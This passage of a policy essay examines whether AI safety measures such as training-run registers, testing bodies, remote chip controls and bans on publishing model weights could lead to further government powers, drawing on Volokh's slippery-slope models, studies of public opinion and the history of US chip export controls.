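In *Slippery slope thinking links religiosity to punishment*, Anderson, Ruisch and Kouchaki (2026) similarly found that more religious people engaged in more slippery-slope thinking, across eight samples from the United States, India and Türkiye. In their pilot study of 392 people, the link remained after they accounted for political views. Slippery-slope thinking also helped explain why more religious people favoured harsher punishment, especially for minor offences.

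These findings don't show which side will accept a slope argument about AI. Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch mostly avoided political topics in their test arguments, and they note that committed partisans might respond differently when an argument supports their own side. They also cite earlier research linking slope thinking to lower trust in other people. Since a slope argument predicts what other people will do, a distrustful person may rate it highly because of a different view of human nature rather than a mistake in reasoning.

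### Are the forecasts accurate?

None of these studies checked whether the predicted outcomes later happened. They measured how convincing, logical or likely people found the arguments, so they cannot show whether conservatives overestimate the danger or liberals underestimate it. Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch suggest that slippery-slope thinking may make small social changes "seem more disastrous than they are", but they did not measure the effects of any such change.

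In 2008, Corner's thesis called it "extremely likely" that British identity cards would become compulsory once the government had introduced them. Parliament abolished the cards in 2010, before they had become compulsory for British citizens. One failed forecast does not prove that the estimate was unreasonable, since an event with a 90% chance fails to happen one time in ten.

A proper test would collect many forecasts, each with a probability and a deadline, and check whether the events that people called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. This would test only part of a slope argument, which also claims that granting A makes a later outcome more likely. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a country that granted A had refused, so researchers would have to estimate the added probability by comparing that country with similar ones that did refuse.

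## How does one power make the next one cheaper to adopt?

Even without a comparison country, a legislator can ask how A would lead to B. One of the easiest routes to check is the cost-lowering slope, in which A reduces the money, knowledge or tools needed for B, or the legal obstacles to it. People who rejected B as too expensive or too difficult then start to accept it. This can happen without anyone treating A as a precedent or changing their mind about whether B is right.

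Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a proposal would give the government, and what each of these would make easier. The two routes from gun registration to confiscation that Volokh finds plausible depend on information and legal power. Experience matters in the case of school vouchers, where a small programme teaches officials which private schools to include and how to supervise them. Voters who liked the idea of a national programme but expected the government to bungle it may then support one, though they may become more sceptical if the small programme fails.

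### The street-camera example

Volokh imagines a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps to deter crime. The first step would be plain cameras, with tapes that the police reuse every day. The next would add face recognition and permanent storage, which would make it much easier to track the government's enemies.

Suppose that, if money were no object, 20% of voters would oppose all cameras, 20% would want plain cameras and nothing more, and 60% would want face recognition but accept plain cameras if they couldn't get it. Suppose also that 30% of the people in each of the two pro-camera groups think any cameras would cost too much. The votes would then be:

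face recognition straight away: 0.7 × 60% = 42%

plain cameras: (0.7 × 20%) + (0.7 × 60%) = 56%

face recognition once the plain cameras are paid for: 60%

A proposal to move directly to face recognition fails, but plain cameras pass. A few years later, someone proposes upgrading the cameras to face recognition at no extra cost, and that passes too. No one's values have changed, but the 18% of voters who liked face recognition and objected only to the price now have no reason to oppose it.

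Those 18% have multi-peaked preferences, which means that they like both extremes better than the middle position. They would rather have no cameras than pay for them, but if the city is going to pay anyway, they want full use of the equipment. Before the first vote, the public divides like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | No cameras | Plain cameras | Face recognition |
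| 18% | No cameras | Face recognition | Plain cameras |
| 14% | Plain cameras | No cameras | Face recognition |
| 42% | Face recognition | Plain cameras | No cameras |

The 14% who most wanted plain cameras have reason to regret their vote, because plain cameras would have failed without them and they ended up with the outcome they liked least. This would not have happened if everyone had single-peaked preferences, meaning that people at each extreme prefer the middle to the opposite extreme. Supporters of the middle position could then have joined one side to install the cameras and the other side to block the upgrade.

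Whether plain cameras lead to face recognition depends on how many people want it and how many object to its cost. Volokh assumes that a change needs about 55% support, because requirements such as approval by a second chamber make laws harder to pass. If only 5% of camera supporters objected to the cost, face recognition would pass immediately with 57%, and installing plain cameras first would make no difference. If only half the public liked face recognition in principle, the upgrade would fail even if it were free. A cost-lowering slope therefore requires that enough people already want the second step and that cost is holding it back. An objector who says that an AI register will lead to censorship should be able to say who wants the censorship and why cost prevents it now.

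The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that the city could also keep B expensive by buying cameras that are incompatible with face recognition. A constitutional right that ruled out B would reassure supporters of A. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* notes that such a right could start a slope in the other direction if it influenced judges or voters to undo A as well.

### Other political routes

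A can also help B without making it cheaper. If people widely evade A, for example, others may demand stricter enforcement.

Voters may also tolerate a series of small changes that they would have rejected as a single large one. Volokh gives the example of a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters wouldn't spend time studying it, journalists would rather cover something new than the sixth step in a series, and people who fight every small step risk looking like extremists. AI laws can be changed in many small steps like this, such as cutting the deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 48.

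The first power may also change the strength of interest groups. Suppose half the public owns guns, and 80% of owners and 25% of non-owners oppose a handgun ban, so 52.5% of the public opposes it. If compulsory training classes gradually reduce ownership to 40% of the public, opposition falls to 47%, even though opinion within each group hasn't changed. An AI law could have a similar effect by creating an industry. If developers must pay outside firms to assess their models, those firms will have money and a reason to lobby for more assessments.

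Finally, a victory can create political momentum. Legislators don't know exactly how powerful a movement is, so they judge partly by whether it won its last fight. When the House passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said that the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Volokh suggests packaging proposals so that each side wins something and neither looks stronger afterwards. A bill that created a testing body and also repealed some older power over AI companies might do this.

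### A register of large training runs

A register would require developers to tell the government when they train a very large model, where, and with how much computing power. This would make licensing and emergency orders easier to adopt, because officials would already know which company to contact and which data centre to inspect. Officials would also gain experience, which they can keep even if the rule is repealed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on large training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still considers the order a precedent, because it showed that officials could administer such reporting.

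Gun registration is an imperfect comparison. A list of gun owners is useful because there are millions of them and the police don't know who they are. Very few companies train frontier models, and most of them are famous. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate that one proposed federal rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Officials would have learned new details about safety tests and security, but they needed little help finding the companies.

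A much lower threshold would change this. If the register covered thousands of start-ups and university laboratories, it might be the only complete list of them, and licensing them all would become far easier. The register could also grow without a new law. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calculated that the cloud computing for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, but acknowledged that even a high threshold might eventually cover much of the industry as companies used more computing power.

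A register of training runs would do little to make censorship easier, because the size of a run doesn't show what views the model's output will express. It also wouldn't expose a developer who lied. According to Ansari, American, European and British oversight has relied on companies' own figures for computing power, with no independent technical way to check them.

### A government testing body

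A testing body would give the government secure computers, procedures for handling unreleased models, and staff who can interpret test results. A licensing office would need all of these, so a government that already had them could make passing a test a condition of release much sooner than one starting from nothing. The government would still need the legal authority to refuse a release. As with vouchers, a bad start could make the next step harder, because if the testers missed obvious dangers, fewer people would trust them to license models.

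The testing body would make it only slightly easier to screen models for political bias, because officials can already put political questions to any public chatbot. It would mainly add access before release, when companies are easiest to pressure. Its expertise in biology would not help anyone judge political answers, and its tests would not make it easier to recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

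### Remote controls on chips

Remote controls on AI chips are the closest parallel to the street cameras, because the government could require the equipment years before deciding how to use it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) see this as an advantage. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, they write that such mechanisms "create optionality for policy-makers", who can decide later whether to use them.

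One kind of control verifies a chip's location by having a server send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. A stronger control would make the chip depend on a digital licence that expires unless an authority renews it. In one design, a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. Ansari considers software-based location checks achievable in the near term, but expects built-in off-switches to need 18 months to four years of research, then another four years to become widespread.

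Location checks could make it cheaper to add a way to disable chips, since both can use the same secure hardware. A government that could verify locations might next require "region locking", which disables a chip if its location cannot be confirmed. U.S. Representative Bill Foster told Reuters of plans for a bill that would both track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, is more cautious. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and postpones measures such as slowing chips down until after a feasibility study. This separates A from B but commits the government to studying B. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July 2026 to add three export-control measures aimed at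 China to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act was one of the measures still under negotiation in November.

How much the Chip Security Act would lower the cost of later controls depends on which kind of tracking the government chooses. The version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose between methods such as periodic audits and location signals (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Audits add nothing to the chip, so they would not make remote disabling cheaper. Location signals might, but possibly not by much. Foster says representatives of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said of the tracking measures, "yeah, of course we can do this", although Nvidia's trade association had called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite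 Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). If Foster is right, companies have already paid for much of the necessary technology, and the bill would lower the cost of later controls by less than its opponents fear.

An off-switch would make abuse much easier. Sastry and colleagues describe chips whose rules a regulator could change through remote software updates. Once such chips were in use, an official who wanted to extend a ban from smugglers to a domestic critic would need new instructions but no new hardware. The off-switch could not change a model's output to favor the government, but the threat of using it might persuade the company to make that change. Nvidia opposes building off-switches into chips, noting in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar also use its chips.

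Sastry and colleagues worry more broadly that compute governance, the practice of governing AI through the chips and data centres it needs, could centralise control over computing power, which is fairly widely distributed today. That could help a government suppress dissent or help a powerful company turn the regulator against its rivals, and hackers could try to take over the off-switches. The paper therefore proposes exempting consumer devices and other small-scale computing, collecting as little private information as possible, and using these controls only where penalties after the harm would come too late. It also recommends safeguards such as court review and a review of the rules at least once a year. These yearly reviews would help remove outdated controls, but they would also give officials a regular chance to tighten the rules in small steps.

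*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip. This would make it harder for one government to punish a critic, but it would also give every participant a veto, as Sastry and colleagues note of similar schemes. A simpler option, analogous to the incompatible camera, is a chip that can report its location but has no mechanism for disabling it.

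Location checks could also make a different B less likely. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the US government could tell where chips had gone, it would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that smugglers route chips through.

### Building capacity before regulating

Winter and Bullock want governments to become better at regulating AI before deciding how much to regulate it. Under their strategy, which they call radical optionality, a government would avoid heavy regulation for now but collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models and hire many more experts. They argue that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive within ten years. They also argue that nobody knows what rules it will need and that building a competent regulator takes years. They would have governments spend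 almost any amount of money on preparation because they think the burden on companies would be negligible.

A cost-lowering slope is a reason to worry about this strategy. Volokh's cautious voter reasons that the government "ought not know how to efficiently do bad things". Winter and Bullock consider a similar objection, that regulators who are given a power will see reasons to use it everywhere. They call the concern legitimate and admit that they can't rule out abuse, but they think deliberately keeping regulators weak is short-sighted. Their answer is oversight by elected officials, and they add that reporting, testing and hiring are not "weighty substantive authorities that lend themselves to abuse".

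They concede more to the objection that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its enemies, so they don't propose expanding emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a president might need to do some of the same things in a real emergency, such as forcing a company to change a dangerous model.

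Winter and Bullock also argue that keeping the government unprepared could lead to harsher regulation. A government that knows little about AI may respond to one dangerous model by panicking and restricting them all, when a well-informed one could restrict only that model. This is plausible, and if true, building capacity now makes one kind of B, panicked overregulation, less likely. But the essay offers little historical evidence for it. One of its main examples of bad regulation is a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. That law failed because legislators predicted the technology badly, not because they panicked.

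Winter and Bullock are right that information and expertise are hard to abuse on their own, since a test report cannot stop a release. Both become more dangerous when officials also have stronger powers. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could use the same report to support a finding of imminent risk and order the release stopped. A legislator who votes for a testing body because it cannot block anything should therefore consider which blocking powers Congress may add later.

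Winter and Bullock's reliance on oversight is less convincing. In the United States they would have Congress and the White House supervise the regulators, but in the Anthropic dispute the executive branch was the apparent abuser. More White House control over the testers would have made that problem worse. Some of their proposals also go beyond information and expertise. They would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, because one written into law can become outdated within months. The agency could then bring more companies under every rule that used the term, without a vote in Congress. Winter and Bullock accept that this is a trade-off and suggest limiting how much authority Congress delegates.

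The Anthropic dispute also suggests that some abuses need very little capacity. The government acted against the company without a compulsory register of training runs, and an official can punish a critic while knowing almost nothing about the critic's models. Licensing every frontier model would take skilled staff, secure facilities and years of practice. Building capacity is therefore more likely to speed up escalation than to aid this crude kind of repurposing, although officials who wanted to demand subtle changes to a model before its release would find a trained testing staff very useful.

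## Why might limits on sharing AI models lead to stronger enforcement?

Limits on sharing AI models could lead to stronger enforcement because they may be easy to evade. A model's weights are files that anyone with enough storage can copy. If people openly evade a law, some voters who never wanted it may still support harsher measures because they dislike seeing any law ignored. Volokh calls this an enforcement-need slippery slope.

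### The marijuana example

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, marijuana is legal, and voters can keep it legal, ban it but enforce the ban lightly (A), or ban it and enforce the ban with intrusive searches and strict penalties (B). As with the street cameras, any change needs 55% support. The imaginary voters divide like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
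|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Legal | Mild ban | Strict ban |
| 20% | Legal | Strict ban | Mild ban |
| 20% | Mild ban | Legal | Strict ban |
| 10% | Mild ban | Strict ban | Legal |
| 10% | Strict ban | Legal | Mild ban |
| 30% | Strict ban | Mild ban | Legal |

The possible votes come out as follows:

from legal to a strict ban: 10 + 10 + 30 = 50%, which fails

from legal to a mild ban: 20 + 10 + 30 = 60%, which passes

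from a mild ban to a strict one: 20 + 10 + 30 = 60%, which passes

from a strict ban back to legal: 10 + 20 + 20 = 50%, which fails

The swing group is the 20% whose first choice is legal marijuana and whose last choice is an unenforced ban. Their preferences are multi-peaked because they think the ban is slightly unwise but open defiance of the law is much worse. They would rather repeal the mild ban than toughen it, but repeal would get only 40% of the vote, so strict enforcement is the best result they can get. Like the people who wanted only plain cameras, the voters who wanted only a mild ban have helped bring about the outcome they like least.

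The result depends on the size of the swing group. If half of its members minded defiance less and preferred a mild ban to a strict one, strict enforcement would get only 50% and fail. The Volokh Conspiracy also gives a version in which the swing group is only 2% of voters, but in that version 54% want a strict ban from the start, one point short of the share needed to pass it.

The urge to enforce a ban can also grow after it passes. Law-abiding dealers leave the trade and criminals replace them, so voters feel less sympathy for the typical dealer. Politicians may find it easier to say a good law needs more enforcement than to admit the law was a mistake. William Howard Taft opposed Prohibition before it passed because he thought it would be difficult or impossible to enforce, but he later upheld harsh enforcement, including warrantless wiretaps.

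### A ban on publishing weights

Suppose Congress bans the publication of weights for any model that could materially help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The main argument for such a ban is that developers cannot control a model after people have downloaded it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in one evaluation. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the later GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

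The ban would stop American companies from publishing such models openly, but people could still pass on copies or download foreign models. As with marijuana, the law-abiding suppliers would leave first. The typical supplier would then be a foreign company or an anonymous uploader, which might make voters more willing to support a crackdown.

Checks on hosting sites would probably come first. A site can easily recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but someone could change a few of the model's weights and produce a different file with almost the same abilities. Congress could stop at requiring large American sites to remove the models that officials identify. If users then moved to foreign sites, the next demand might be for internet providers to block those sites. That power would be much more dangerous, because a government could use the same system to block a newspaper.

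Officials might also regulate the computers that run the models. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most people who wanted to run such a model privately would have to rent the hardware, so a government could make cloud providers identify their customers. It could apply this rule only to customers who rent a great deal of computing power at once, which would exempt almost everyone. Requiring providers to inspect what each customer is running would be far more intrusive.

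A group that wanted to avoid these checks could buy its own chips, which would strengthen the case for tracking chips. Enforcement could cover data-centre chips but not home computers. Inspecting private computers would make sense only if a banned model could run on one and officials were determined to find every copy. Congress could rule out such inspections by punishing people for publishing a banned model but not for possessing one.

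The Volokh Conspiracy recommends pairing a first step with assurances that the feared next step will be rejected, but a later Congress could repeal any assurance that is only a statute. The pressure for stronger enforcement also depends on what supporters promise. If they say the ban will keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands, every leaked copy will look like a failure that calls for a response. They can tolerate some leaks without changing the law if they instead say the ban will delay the spread of such models by six months.

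### Jeremy Howard's argument from 2023

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that controls on AI models would either fail or require mass surveillance. The essay was largely a response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues.

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than they can guarantee that a computer or a pen is. He concludes that a government that insists on safety must keep the model itself away from the public and let people use it only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. But the full model is more powerful than the service, so companies, governments and criminals will want it. They could train their own for about $100 million or steal the weights.

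Howard thought that people around the world could get around limits on computing power by training a model together over the internet, using the graphics chips they use for games. By Howard's account, the world had more computing capacity for gaming than for AI in 2023. Howard concluded that ensuring compliance with the proposed safety rules would require bombing data centres and "global surveillance of all computers". Yo Shavit, an AI policy expert who had studied ways of monitoring chips, had already called policing personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

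The argument shows what perfect enforcement would require, but not that anyone would choose it. Governments tolerate some evasion of nearly every law, and a control on AI could be useful even if a few determined groups got around it. An enforcement-need slope also requires enough people to prefer surveillance to a law that some people evade, and Howard gives little reason to expect that they would. The leading open models in late 2026 came from companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon, rather than from volunteers with gaming computers.

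Howard preferred to regulate how people use models. Developers would be free to publish weights, but anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need a safety audit first. This avoids the slope toward stronger enforcement, because officials would not need to control who had a copy of the weights. Regulating use offers less protection against someone who wants to cause a disaster and ignores the rules. To address this, Howard proposed securing the things an attacker would need, such as benchtop DNA printers. That would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

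### The gap between open and closed models

Supporters of regulation can reply to Howard that a few companies train the most capable models in a few large data centres, so a government can regulate those companies without watching anyone at home. This reply works best for the newest models, and how long it works for any particular capability depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and by this method the gap grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon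 Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gaps would be longer if they included models that companies had built but not yet released.

Other measurements suggest a longer delay for the most worrying abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

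If a government regulated only closed models, people who wanted an unrestricted model of similar ability would have to wait three to ten months. An American ban on publishing weights would barely lengthen that wait. It would remove Amazon Ergo, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is more capable, and its developer, Moonshot, is in China. To have much effect, the ban would need either China's cooperation or measures to stop Americans from downloading Chinese models, and the second option leads directly to website blocking and checks on cloud customers.

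The reply to Howard weakens further as capable models need less computing power. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that trend continues, an ability that needs a data centre in December 2026 will be available on a home computer by the end of 2027. Fully enforcing a ban on all models with that ability would then require inspecting private computers. A ban on only the newest and largest models would avoid this, but it would stop covering the ability just as it became easiest to obtain. A year's delay may be enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software, but it is less likely to be enough to prepare for an engineered pathogen.

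Governments can also respond to evasion by giving up on control and investing in defence. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a security newsletter from June 2026, interpreted a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as telling organisations to prepare because the agencies believed they could no longer keep AI's offensive abilities from malicious users.

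### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

American export controls on AI chips are an example of a government responding to evasion. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced strict licensing for exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes how BIS tightened the rules from November 2023. To stop Chinese companies from buying through other countries, BIS required a licence for exports to firms headquartered in China and certain other countries, wherever those firms operated. It also asked exporters to notify it about some chips just below the performance limit, but exempted chips for consumer applications.

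In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which greatly expanded licensing requirements for chips worldwide. The rule also controlled the export of some model weights, but according to the law firm Hogan Lovells it applied to closed-weight models, so it did not restrict models whose weights the developer had published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies.

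That decision left some doubt about the older restrictions. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to acquire advanced Nvidia chips without the necessary licences. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still covered such subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

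Some controls also became looser. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule under which officials would review some exports to China, including Nvidia's H200 chips, case by case instead of presuming that they would refuse them. But the rule also added checks. Its text in the Federal Register (2026) required buyers to screen their customers for unauthorised remote access, and applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places.

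Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that its export rules did not cover cloud computing, a position it took again in 2014. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rented out chips in this way. The Justice Department was also investigating it over possible export violations.

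The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 greatly narrowed this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That threshold is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 15,800 units. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers them likely routes for smuggling.

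Three of these steps responded to evasion or a suspected loophole: the 2023 rule on company headquarters, the May 2026 guidance and the November 2026 rule. All three were escalation, because they served the original purpose of limiting China's access to computing power. The November rule also formally repealed most of the broadest measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The new duties fell on chip suppliers, data centres and their corporate customers. None of the rules set up inspections of private computers, and the November threshold is far above anything an individual would use at home.

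Evasion of the chip controls has continued to lead to demands for more enforcement, including the proposals in Congress to track chips. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the House had already passed a bill on remote access from Representative Michael Lawler, who described cloud computing as a way for China to "sidestep" the controls. But this fits only part of Volokh's model, because there is little sign that people who had opposed the controls began to support stricter ones because they disliked seeing them ignored. Politicians who wanted a tough policy towards China from the start could have made the same demands.

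A ban on publishing weights would probably create stronger pressure for enforcement than the chip controls do, because copying a file is much easier than smuggling hundreds of chips. It would also meet stronger resistance, because blocking downloads or searching home computers would affect millions of American voters, while the chip controls mainly restrict foreign companies.

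## Do people come to accept monitoring once it exists?

On an attitude-altering slope, the existence of A makes voters more willing to accept B by changing their minds about what a government may rightly do. That doesn't happen in the street-camera and marijuana examples. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* cites the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total ban on guns and thought the only real point of banning assault weapons was to "desensitize the public" to regulation, in preparation for confiscation. An objector to AI safety powers might similarly fear that people who are used to government tests for weapons risks would later accept tests for political opinions.

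### Why a law might change people's minds

Most people have no time to study drugs, police searches or AI models, so they use the law as a clue. Someone who knows nothing about peyote may reasonably assume it is dangerous because Congress banned it, presumably after consulting experts. The Volokh Conspiracy calls this the is-ought heuristic, because people infer what the law ought to be from what it is. This can be sensible if they treat the law as evidence rather than proof.

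How much a law should change someone's mind depends on how far they trust the people who passed it. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that frontier models need government testing. The voter also believes that Congress would require testing 80% of the time if it were needed and 20% of the time if it were not. If Congress then requires testing, the voter's estimate should rise to:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

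A voter who suspects Congress of doing favours for large companies might put those two figures at 60% and 50%. The same law would then raise that voter's estimate to only about 55%.

The Volokh Conspiracy conjectures that this effect is more likely when many voters have no strong views, when voters are pragmatists rather than ideologues, when they trust the legal system, and when the subject seems to need experts. It acknowledges that these conjectures are unproven. AI testing is complicated and unfamiliar, which should make the effect stronger. But an AI law would do little to change the views of people who see it as a deal between politicians and big companies.

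The effect also depends on which justification people read into the law. The Volokh Conspiracy gives the example of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will conclude that the government may photograph drivers who are breaking traffic laws. Others will conclude that it may record anything people do in public, which would also justify cameras all over the city to catch street criminals. Over time, people forget the original debate and remember only the law, so supporters of citywide cameras can claim that it rested on the broader justification.

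People could interpret a law that requires tests for biological-weapons risks narrowly, as permission for officials to check AI models for mass-casualty dangers, or broadly, as permission to decide what an AI model tells the public. The broad interpretation would justify censorship. Legislators can't ensure that people remember the narrow reason for the law, even if they write it into the text.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

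In January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city, at first as a trial, using cameras that read number plates. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys of 1,600 to 3,040 people each, which covered opinions of the charge rather than of privacy. Among people who had an opinion, support for the charge fell from 43% in 2004 to 34% in 2005, just before the trial. It rose to 53% after four months of charging, 65% in 2007 and 68% in 2011.

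Each survey sampled different people, in slightly different areas, so the surveys can't show how individuals' opinions changed. Eliasson checked the areas separately and found negligible differences between them. Opinion in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, still resembled opinion in Stockholm before the trial, so having the charge probably made a difference. But other things changed in Stockholm too. The share of newspaper articles that were positive about the charge rose from 3% to 42%, and all the main parties eventually accepted it.

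Seeing the charge work does not seem to fully explain why people came to support it. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%, but Eliasson found that people's belief in the benefits rose only a little in 2006 and had returned to roughly its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who thought the charge did nothing. Among drivers who often paid it, support rose from 15% to 53%.

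Eliasson suggests several other explanations, including status quo bias, a reluctance to change the current arrangement. This would have led people to oppose the charge before 2006 and to oppose abolishing it afterwards. Some feared problems, such as overcrowded trains, also did not occur. Many people seem to have forgotten changing their minds. In 2006, 29% of respondents were supporters who said they had become more positive that year, but in 2007 only 13% of respondents remembered doing so.

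### Smoking bans

Researchers in France followed about 1,500 smokers and 500 non-smokers from before the indoor smoking bans until several years afterwards. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* reports that support for the bans rose after they took effect and kept rising. Participants could easily see that the law worked, because the share who noticed smoking in bars fell from at least 94% to 4%.

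Support can also grow while people notice the drawbacks. In Ireland, about three-quarters of bar workers thought before the smoking ban that it was needed to protect their health, and more than 90% thought so afterwards. But *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions* also found that more of them came to think the ban would keep customers away.

Results are more mixed for newer smoking bans in places such as parks, campuses and blocks of flats. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places* (Boderie, Sheikh and colleagues, 2023) classes 12 studies as before-and-after comparisons. Support rose in six and did not change significantly in the other six, but one of the studies showing a rise measured opinion only after the ban, at six months and three years.

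Only one of the 12 studies had a comparison site. On a university campus that banned smoking, the average attitude improved from 2.52 to 1.71 on a five-point scale where lower scores are more favourable. On a campus without a ban, it barely changed, from 2.59 to 2.63.

### Learning or rationalising?

People who change their minds about a measure within days of its taking effect have probably not had time to learn much about how it works. The psychologist Kristin Laurin relied on this reasoning in three field studies. In the largest, she surveyed 621 Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and once within days after it. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that attitudes to the Trump presidency became more favourable after the inauguration, even among people who had preferred another candidate.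 The association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that this happened whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion.

Laurin also surveyed 248 Ontario smokers twice around the start of a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Those who took the second survey after the ban began reported less past smoking in those places than they had in the first survey. Those who took it just before the ban began gave much the same figures both times. Laurin thinks people remembered less smoking in the banned places because this made the law feel like less of a loss.

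These studies are good evidence that people sometimes adjust their views to fit a new situation. They don't show how long the adjustment lasts, and Laurin did not ask whether people would accept a further step. Laurin notes that people often dislike the status quo intensely, and thinks they rationalise it mainly when it feels real and inescapable.

### Cameras in British neighbourhoods

Public cameras are a closer parallel to AI monitoring, and support for them usually fell after they were installed. *Assessing the impact of CCTV* (Gill and Spriggs, 2005), an evaluation for the British Home Office, reports surveys of people in 12 areas before the cameras arrived and again about 14 to 20 months later. The share who were happy about the cameras fell in nine areas, and the drop was statistically significant in five of them. The largest drop was from 89% to 69%, which still left a large majority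 in favour.

The reason was that people had lost faith in the cameras, not that they were concerned about privacy. The share of residents who thought the cameras had reduced crime was 12 to 55 percentage points lower than the share who had expected them to. Their doubts were reasonable, because only two of the 13 schemes with crime data showed a significant fall in crime compared with similar areas, and other factors could explain one of those. About 17% of people had worried beforehand about civil liberties, and in most areas that share fell by two to seven points.

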